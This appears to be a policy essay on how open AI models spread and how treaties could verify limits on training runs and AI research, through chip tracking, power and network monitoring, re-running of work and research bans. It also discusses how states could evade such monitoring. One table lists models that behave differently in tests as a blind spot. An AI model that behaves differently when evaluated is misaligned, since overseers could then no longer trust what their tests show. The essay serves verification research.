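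The true gap is probably larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also do not release some of their best closed models, so a capability may exist for months before Epoch starts measuring the gap.

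In July 2026, AISI published results from its own tests of hacking ability. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months, though AISI treats this figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. For models released in most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. These lags don't show how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026.

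Epoch's estimate of the average lag had grown slightly from its previous figure of three months, while AISI's had shrunk. The two estimates cover different abilities and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect a steady trend. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

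### Why a fixed threshold ages

Even if nobody released any weights, training a model to a given level of capability would become cheaper as developers found better methods and data. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today drops below a threshold of 10²⁵ after

t = ln 10 / ln g years.

| Yearly fall in compute required | What the estimate covers | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
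|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | A combined score on many benchmarks | 1.3 |
| 16 times | The most efficient models, 2023–2025, low estimate | 0.8 |
| 60 times | The most efficient models, 2023–2025, high estimate | 0.6 |

The slowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 test results to study pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of nearly three each year.

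The middle estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods and data improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute required fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the values of k from the three generations of Meta's models implied annual factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

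MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. It tracks only the models that used compute most efficiently in their time, and it includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Its estimates may overstate progress, since developers may have tuned newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute each time they answer.

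AI efficiency may not keep improving at past rates if an agreement limits compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, a new model design, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger runs, so growth in compute may account for part of the apparently steady progress in methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. If so, keeping algorithms secret would slow the spread of AI capability less than the usual name for these gains, "algorithmic progress", might lead readers to expect.

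Developers have already matched GPT-4's capability using fewer than 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored higher on Epoch's index, with less than a sixth of the training compute. Its weights were also open, so others could use it without training a model themselves.

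The falling compute requirement makes proliferation gradual. Suppose the 10²⁶ run costs $100 million today. The compute that a dollar buys also grows by about 1.5 times a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Together with an efficiency gain of three times a year, this would cut the cost to $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and $1.1 million after three. More companies, universities and governments could afford the run each year, and no visible event would mark when each became able to. This supports the first premise of the argument about development and use, but only for training. When a developer releases a model's weights, access may expand within a day from a few thousand employees to anyone with suitable hardware.

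A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time, even as it becomes too weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that once covered only the leading developers will cover more and more of their competitors. Meanwhile, capabilities that once required compute above the threshold will become achievable with less.

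Barnett proposes repeatedly lowering the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ has to fall to 10²⁴ within 1.3 years and to 10²³ 1.3 years later. Each reduction would cover more ordinary work and smaller clusters, which are harder to find. He therefore also wants to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without such limits, he expects compute controls to fail eventually, for example if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

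### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Knowledge and trained models can be copied without limit. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly moved many advanced ones into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own.

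Defenders reply that advanced chips are scarce enough to matter. A handful of factories make nearly all of them, using machines and memory from a few suppliers. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. The cost of frontier training also keeps the number of first developers small. Hatz adds that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies won't transfer.

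In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) compare advanced chips to uranium enrichment plants, since both are physical inputs that few actors have. But they think it is nearly impossible to prevent the spread of a finished model, and recommend rules on how states behave instead. They also claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. Some states have latent nuclear capability, meaning they could use their civilian technology to build weapons, which suggests that this claim overstates the contrast.

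Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different stages of AI's spread. Every new nuclear weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium, but an AI model can be copied after a single huge training run. Controls on chips can therefore delay the first developer of a capability without stopping those who copy it. The controls can still limit how much the copiers do, because running one copy takes a few chips but running hundreds of thousands at once takes a data centre.

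AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas an AI model's usefulness depends on how well it performs. A country competing with the leader may gain little from last year's model. But that model may be good enough for someone attacking a hospital's computers, because it only has to beat the hospital's defences.

### An early forecast

In July 2024, before most of these measurements, Kembery warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that regulators were relying too heavily on the link between dangerous AI and huge data centres. Kembery named five developments that could weaken that link: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models.

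The forecast about small models has held up well so far. Kembery cited a projection that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or by a factor of about four each year, which is slightly slower than in the $100 million example. Kembery also thought an open-weight model might lead the frontier as early as 2024, but open-weight models have remained close behind it and still trail by months.

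Augmentation means getting more from an existing model through better prompts, tools or a little extra training. Kembery cited gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1 per cent of the cost. Developers have since made large gains with reasoning models, without relying only on a larger first stage of training. In the data that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But leading companies made those gains on their own models, while Kembery was more concerned about outsiders upgrading old ones.

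Decentralised training was marginal in 2024. One network that Kembery examined offered 85 advanced chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. The methods have improved since, but Barnett still treats training a dangerous model across small, unmonitored clusters as a future possibility.

The forecast about hidden models is the hardest to check because a model that its developer had successfully concealed would not appear in Epoch's data. Kembery also counted models as hidden if they escape reporting rules by falling below a compute threshold, and these certainly exist. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU's threshold, although anyone can download it.

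## What can be observed of large AI training runs

Copying a model is hard for outsiders to see, but training a leading one takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Such a training run is the part of AI development most like a uranium enrichment plant. Both need machines that few companies can make, a building to house them and a steady supply of power. In both cases, output depends on how many machines run and for how long, so an inspector who can count the machines can calculate the most they could have produced.

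For a training run of F operations, on chips that each do r useful operations a second for t seconds,

chips needed = F / (r × t)

An H100, the Nvidia chip used in many of the large training runs of 2023 and 2024, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for other chips. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

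| Size of run (operations) | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for one year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 79 | 0.11 MW |

Forty-five megawatts would supply roughly 40,000 American homes, while the 320 chips for the smallest run would fit in a room. A developer that can spend a year on a run needs only a quarter of the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computation per watt grows 1.6-fold a year as chips improve. At that rate, the 45 megawatts would fall to 28 after one year and 18 after two. The number of operations needed for a given capability is also falling, which reduces the power needed further.

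Although AI training resembles uranium enrichment in some ways, it is harder to inspect afterwards. An inspector who reaches an enrichment plant a month late can still weigh the uranium, but a finished training run leaves only the files the operator decides to keep. Someone therefore has to collect the evidence while the chips are running.

### What a verifier has to establish

Scher and Thiergart consider three policy goals: finding out where AI chips are, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and making sure that evaluators test the right model. They estimate how soon governments could have each of the tools for these goals, assuming political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of these estimates. They also assume that the opponent is a state ready to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They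 want verification and enforcement to make violations many times harder for such a state, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long, so that a 90-day run would take 25 years.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, used a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Starting from an IAEA framework, they divide the problem into four claims that a verifier has to check:

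1. The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says it did.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rule requires.
3. The operators of known data centres have accounted for all their use.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rule.

A violator will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. If monitors have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a lie about any one of the first three claims, but only a 20 per cent chance for the fourth, that there are no hidden data centres, the violator will build a hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

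Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to cover each of the four claims more than once. The first is security features inside the chips. Two more use devices that inspectors attach from outside. Network taps intercept data passing between chips, and sensors measure quantities such as power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think states could have the layers that rely on people soonest. They expect violators could get around the technical layers until substantial further research has been done.

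They call the six layers largely independent, which may be an overstatement. If each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would expose it 98 per cent of the time. But whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on someone in the project revealing the violation, and a small, loyal staff could defeat all three. If those three succeed or fail together, the figure drops to 94 per cent, and much further if the technical layers aren't ready.

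The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the least intrusive.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What the inspected party has to provide | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | There is a data centre here of roughly this size | Nothing | Yes |
| Power data and permits | The site could run about this many chips | Public records, unless a rival obtains them by spying | Yes, but only in some countries |
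| Chip sales records | This buyer received this many chips | Records from manufacturers and sellers | In company files, with no complete international record |
| Declared inventories | These chips are at these sites | A list, with every sale and move | No, though the technology is simple |
| Inspections | The list is accurate and the chips have stayed put | Entry, cameras and checks at the gates | Not for AI chips under any treaty |
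| Network and power sensors | The chips are not working together on a large run | Access to the equipment and sometimes a brief look at the code | As prototypes |
| Records produced by the chips | The chips ran the declared software | Secure chips and encrypted logs | In part, but unproven against a state |
| Re-running samples of work | The declared work really took place | Code, data and saved models, for use in a trusted data centre | As small pilots |

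### Looking from outside

Epoch AI maps American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the method. AI chips produce so much heat that operators put cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, where researchers can count the units and measure the fans. They use these figures to estimate how much heat the site can remove, then its power, and then its computing capacity and cost. Epoch also used permits for gas turbines at Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, and estimated the site's power at 691 megawatts.

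Estimates from cooling equipment can be too high or too low by a factor of two. A site that Epoch put at 45 megawatts might have from 22 to 90, enough to complete between half of a 10²⁶ run and two such runs in 90 days. In November 2025 the map covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch warns that sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and our 10²⁶ run needs less than half that much power. Outsiders may not know who is renting the computers even at a well-known site.

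A government hiding a training run would not publish its permits, and searching for unusual power use might not help much. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, while some 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could probably find power away from the public grid. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers. Power use is better evidence when an agreement requires a site to be idle, because chips can't train anything without electricity, though inspectors would still have to check for backup generators.

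Very large sites are easy to find, but a lawful one could quickly be put to prohibited use, like a finished enrichment plant in a state that has not decided whether to build a bomb. If all 691 megawatts at Prometheus powered chips like those in the first table, and the chips worked together, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about six days. With a breakout time this short, monthly inspections could miss the whole run.

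### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to tracking data centres. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would waste most of their time. They would also have to ask for entry to those that house classified government networks. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories, where monitors could record each new chip and then track it to its data centre.

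But millions of chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. If there were three million and governments found 99 per cent, the missing 30,000 would almost be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days.

Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, owners would register their chips and where they keep them, and inspectors would check a random sample at each site. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would need to identify each chip by something the owner can't fake, which rules out ordinary serial numbers. They would also need cameras and jointly monitored gates to stop the owner moving chips between visits. The START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons included similar continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up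 the register and start counting chips within a year, and have the gates working within two.

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. However, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can use it to make another device reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect this location check to take two to four years to develop.

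### Working out what the chips are doing

An operator could show that it had not carried out a forbidden training run by accounting for how its chips were used. It would declare its work, let inspectors verify enough of it, and argue that too little chip time was left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The larger the site, the larger the share of its work inspectors have to verify. In a year, 100,000 of the chips in our example can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors have to verify about 92 per cent of that capacity to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, and more than 99 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁵.

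The gap between declared and actual computation can be larger than this even when a developer is honest. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run correctly described as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If all the work at a site were like that, a third of the chips' operations would be missing from the declared total, and a violator could pass off secret training as repetition. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how efficiently a given job should run on given machines and how much power it should draw, then comparing the results with measurements, but they list this calculation among the problems researchers still have to solve.

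Measuring power is less intrusive than reading code, but easier to fool. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses about 40 per cent of a chip's maximum computing rate and serving users about 20 per cent. A violator could slow its training until the two looked alike. The run would then need twice as long or twice as many chips, which a state might accept. To make this harder, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors read the code once, while the chips do an approved job, and record the power use and network traffic. After that, the inspectors would only take measurements, and would ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Researchers have had some success in recognising jobs this way, but not against an operator who was trying to deceive them.

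Another option is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. In a large training run, groups work on different batches of data and regularly share corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 800 gigabytes. A group that serves users only needs to send out text. If it produces 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, it sends 0.4 megabytes a second. Over a connection limited to that rate, sending one set of corrections would take 23 days.

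Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group alone would need about 62 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which more than meets their hundredfold standard. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could introduce these limits on connection speed within a year. But the limits would also hinder lawful work with images and video, and they may fail if developers find ways to train with much less communication between chips. They also do little to prevent smaller runs, since the same 128 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in less than eight months.

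### Evidence from the chips and the code

Chips that record their own work could give inspectors the clearest view of it. H100s already have a secret key and a protected mode for running approved code, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand a capable state. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory to be compared with the work the chip's owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the main design would take two to five years. Baker and colleagues warn that some of these tools could also stop chips from working, and recommend that several parties approve any such action.

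Companies are beginning to sell related technology for other purposes. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in protected hardware. The standard keeps a model's weights encrypted until the hardware proves that it meets conditions set by the model's builder. The proof includes signatures made with keys inside the hardware, but nobody can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the key. OPAQUE has run this process on real chips, but its public tests use synthetic data, so passing them is little evidence that a particular machine is secure.

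The most intrusive method in the table is to repeat some of the work:

1. During training, the developer keeps the code, data and settings, and saves copies of the model at intervals.
2. The verifier chooses a few of these intervals.
3. A data centre that both sides trust loads the model saved at the start of an interval and repeats the training.
4. If the result matches the model saved at the end, the data centre reports a match and keeps everything else secret.

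The verifier needs far fewer chips than the developer because it repeats only samples. It can also learn whether the developer used a forbidden kind of data or model design. But the two sides must first build the trusted data centre, and each must be confident that nobody in the supply chain has put a hidden weakness in its chips. Baker and colleagues add that researchers need tests to detect code and data designed to pass this check falsely. Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running would take one to five years to develop. Even a perfect match confirms only the work the developer declared, so inspectors would still need to account for the remaining chips.

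### Prototypes in 2026

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported that engineers were working on some of these tools by August 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, gives its own account in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is making a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

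The pilots are much smaller than the runs they would have to monitor. A rack typically holds a few dozen chips, about a thousandth of the 32,000 in the 10²⁶ run. Amodo's builders are also still asking companies and governments which claims matter most. Their examples are that certain chips only serve users, that a company is running a model that passed particular tests, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data. A tool that can verify one of these claims may be useless for verifying another.

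Anthropic and its collaborators have built a tool that relies on mathematics instead of secure chips. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve generates a proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. This addresses Scher and Thiergart's third policy goal, because an evaluator otherwise can't be sure that the model it tested is the one customers are using. A verifier can check the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds, but generating the proof takes 72 to 94 times the normal computation. FlashProve covers running a model, not training one. If someone extended it to training at 72 times the computation, proving our 10²⁶ run in 90 days would take 2.3 million chips, so re-running samples looks much more practical.

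These prototypes would not be ready if governments wanted an agreement now. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. On this view, verification research mainly lowers the economic cost of a treaty, since governments can already check that a known site has no power.

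### Ways around the monitoring

A government might keep some chips off the register and run them at an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 if it had the chips, so they mainly propose monitoring chip production and sales. They think tracking critical equipment, such as the machines that print the circuits, could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Governments could also check what experts are working on, since only hundreds to thousands can contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, though this would intrude on their privacy. Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellites, as defectors were against the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

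Developers can also divide a run among several sites, and Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a run among 20 sites might cost 30 per cent more, which a state could easily afford. With the same 30 per cent increase, our 10²⁶ run would need about 42,000 chips, or nine sites with up to 5,000 each. War on the Rocks distinguishes this from the problem of hidden clusters, because the authorities may know about every site without realising that the sites are being used together. Baker and colleagues address split runs by treating all the chips under one organisation's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart would monitor smaller sites and limit the data that can pass between them. Both approaches bring many more lawful users under inspection.

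The bandwidth limits and code inspections are needed mainly because developers could disguise training as serving users. A more drastic answer is to make chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers behind an October 2026 working paper on such chips, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make these restricted chips instead of ones capable of training frontier models. Governments would still have to deal with the chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart, who considered a similar idea in 2024, warned that people could probably adapt some of the specialised chips available at the time to train models. They also thought a capable state might get around the restriction by moving some of the operations to other chips.

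Opponents may also improve faster than the equipment. Scher and Thiergart use a framework in which the strongest attack involves about 1,000 people and up to a billion dollars. They write that a state with AI systems as capable as human experts might instead use 100,000 AIs. Defenders can update software in response, but chips and tamper-proof cases take years to replace. Scher and Thiergart doubt that any mechanism designed now would work against superintelligent systems.

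Monitoring large runs may also miss progress made through many smaller ones. A hundred runs of 10²⁴ operations use as much compute as one run of 10²⁶, but each needs only 320 chips for 90 days. None would break a limit of 10²⁵ on a single run, and a developer could use them together to learn which data and methods work best. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a run is only a rough proxy for danger, and say agreements may eventually have to cover later training and the running of finished models.

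Baker and colleagues' approach covers some of this, because it applies to any use of thousands of chips for several months. A company that did all hundred runs at once on 32,000 chips would have to declare them, and a verifier could check the code and data, but a separate laboratory with 320 chips would not have to declare its runs. Baker and colleagues exclude such work partly to avoid government intrusion into small-scale computing and partly because checking it would require more precise methods.

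## Whether AI research itself can be verified

A laboratory with 320 chips is too small for most monitoring schemes to cover, and it would struggle to train a leading model. But it might find a method that lets others train one with far less computing power. This kind of research is the hardest part of AI work to verify, because it can begin with an idea and a test that takes an afternoon.

### Why restrict research at all?

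In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they propose it because they don't think a limit on compute would last without it.

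Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, then in ten years 16 chips could do what almost a million can do today. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

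Research on distributed training would also weaken the monitoring. More efficient chips would too, because they would let a hidden data centre draw less power.

Limiting chips alone might not slow research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more than eight H100s. Nine needed hardly any computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. These figures leave out failed experiments and closed companies' unpublished research. The computation behind a typical innovation was growing 2.5-fold a year, so tight limits on chips may slow research more in future than they would have in the past.

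### What the draft agreement would ban

The draft covers four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A technical body would divide the four kinds into prohibited research and *controlled research*, which is legal but monitored. The draft calls both "restricted", but below, *restricted research* means only the prohibited kind. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish restricted research, or supply chips for it, so developers couldn't escape the rules by spreading a project over several countries.

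Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers, punish violations and give people a safe way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

The draft also provides for inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the agreement's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it.

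Inspectors could also find evidence of restricted research in a later training run. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The check would work like this:

1. The developer shows the inspectors its code and data before the run starts.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site compare the code with a list of approved techniques.
3. If the code contains a technique that isn't on the list, they refuse permission.
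4. If the technique is new, they treat it as evidence that somebody has done restricted research.

The evidence does not identify who did the research, and it may have an innocent explanation. AI companies have unpublished methods, so an inspector who finds an unfamiliar one can't tell whether it predates the ban unless the companies have already disclosed what they knew, which they would be reluctant to do.

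### Twenty-eight ways to check

The draft gives only a few paragraphs to verifying the research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance, especially in countries that have signed. It leaves open which research to ban.

Scher first considers what makes research easier or harder to detect. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and more chips to find out whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. The people who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and a ban would deter most of them. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes about two years would take 20 years at 10 per cent of the effort. Progress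 might slow less than that, because the people who carried on could be unusually able or determined.

The second part lists 28 measures, which Scher ranks informally within each group. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state programme, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources. Scher identifies some of the blind spots in the tables below, and others follow from how the measures work. "Authority" means the international body that would carry out verification.

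Eight measures would help against secret projects.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels, rewards and asylum | Insiders, through the authority | Any project with an unhappy member | A small, loyal team |
| Spying on known high-risk targets | National intelligence agencies | Hiring, chip rentals, messages | People who aren't on the list |
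| Searching for unknown projects | National intelligence agencies | Large purchases, careless public clues | Small clusters |
| Interviews | Inspectors, perhaps with the home state present | Contradictory stories | Practised liars |
| International search warrants | Inspectors, with a judge's approval | Notes, code, experiment logs | Places nobody suspects |
| Orders from leaders not to take part | Heads of government | Nothing directly, but insiders may report more | A project the leader secretly wants |
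| Lie detection | Examiners | Hints worth following up | Much, since polygraphs are unreliable |
| Sting operations | Police and intelligence agencies | People willing to join or supply a project | Teams that deal only with friends |

Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the authority.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
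| Code review by AI | Software that inspectors oversee | Forbidden methods in code and logs | Code kept elsewhere, or written to fool the software |
| Resident auditors | The authority's staff | Work that doesn't match declarations | Work done off site |
| Monitoring of work devices | Employers, with inspectors | Suspicious files and activity | Personal devices |
| Checks on chip-design software | The few companies that sell it | Forbidden chip designs | New algorithms |
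| Checks at chip factories | Manufacturers | Chips with unexplained improvements | New algorithms |
| Signed statements of compliance | Several employees from different divisions | Careless violations | Employees who lie together |
| Registration of research plans | Researchers and the authority | Accidental violations | Unregistered work, surprising results |
| Review before publication | The authority | Forbidden results about to spread | Results that stay secret |
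| Education for researchers | The authority | Nothing directly, but it helps whistleblowers | Deliberate violations |
| Records available on request | Organisations and inspectors | Gaps and contradictions | Work that nobody recorded |
| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | Outside evaluators | Models better than their declared training explains | Secret models, or models that behave differently in tests |
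| Secure workplaces | Employers | Use of personal devices at work | Work after hours |

The remaining eight concern declared chips and the spread of models and methods.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What it could catch or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of training code for new methods | Inspectors | Secret discoveries used on monitored chips | Their use on hidden chips |
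| Monitoring of what people ask models to do | Automated filters | AI systems doing restricted research | Disguised requests, hidden chips |
| Review of training data | Inspectors | Forbidden improvements in data | Improvements that are hard to define |
| Monitoring of all chip activity | Chip owners and inspectors | Some forbidden experiments | Experiments that resemble legal work |
| Chips that run only approved models | Chip makers and owners | Use of models that can do research | Hacked chips, misjudged models |
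| Limits on training AI researchers | Governments | New models that can automate research | Abilities that tests don't reveal |
| Limits on their spread | Companies and governments | Releases and some thefts | Theft by a capable state |
| Secrecy about methods and data | Companies | Quick copying | Small ideas that leak |

Scher says that five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense, because they discourage or prevent violations without providing information about them. Several others have long-standing precedents. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

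He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated review of code and AI use to work best in declared organisations. Interviews and signed statements could begin quickly, but chip monitoring needs more research. He is unsure how easy verification would be, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

### Ten people and 320 chips

Suppose ten researchers with 320 H100s are looking for a training method that needs less compute. In 90 days their chips can do 10²⁴ operations. It would take them about five minutes to repeat all the training in the paper that introduced the transformer. Half of the innovations that Barnett counted took about 10²¹ operations or fewer, so the team could run a thousand projects of that size. But if the trend he found continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, and the team could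 run only one such project. Much of the case for or against verification depends on how much frontier research relies on compute, which nobody outside the companies knows.

Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If ten of the best-known left their jobs to work on a secret project, an agency that tracked employment would probably notice. It would learn nothing if they kept their jobs and worked on the project at weekends, or if the team came from the 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. Interviews would produce many false leads. If inspectors gave a lie detector test to 5,000 people, including the ten working on the project, and it caught eight of the ten but wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten, they would have about 507 suspects, fewer than 2 per cent of them guilty.

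The chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. Ten academics would have trouble explaining where they got that much money, and financial intelligence agencies might notice the purchase. A large AI company or a defence ministry could hide the expense in a budget for something else.

The team has twenty times as many chips as the draft allows outside monitored sites. If it worked inside a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, it would use 0.3 per cent of them, and its power use might look no different from other users'. Reviewing the code would be more useful than monitoring chips or power use, because the new method has to appear in the code.

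A team outside the system would have to get its chips without the authority noticing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this becomes easier as the number of chips falls. The team could also hide its chips in twenty groups of 16. The draft forbids this, but each group would look legal. Or it could use only 16 chips, which can do 10²¹ operations in about two days. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, even supporters of a pause on training concede that someone training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect.

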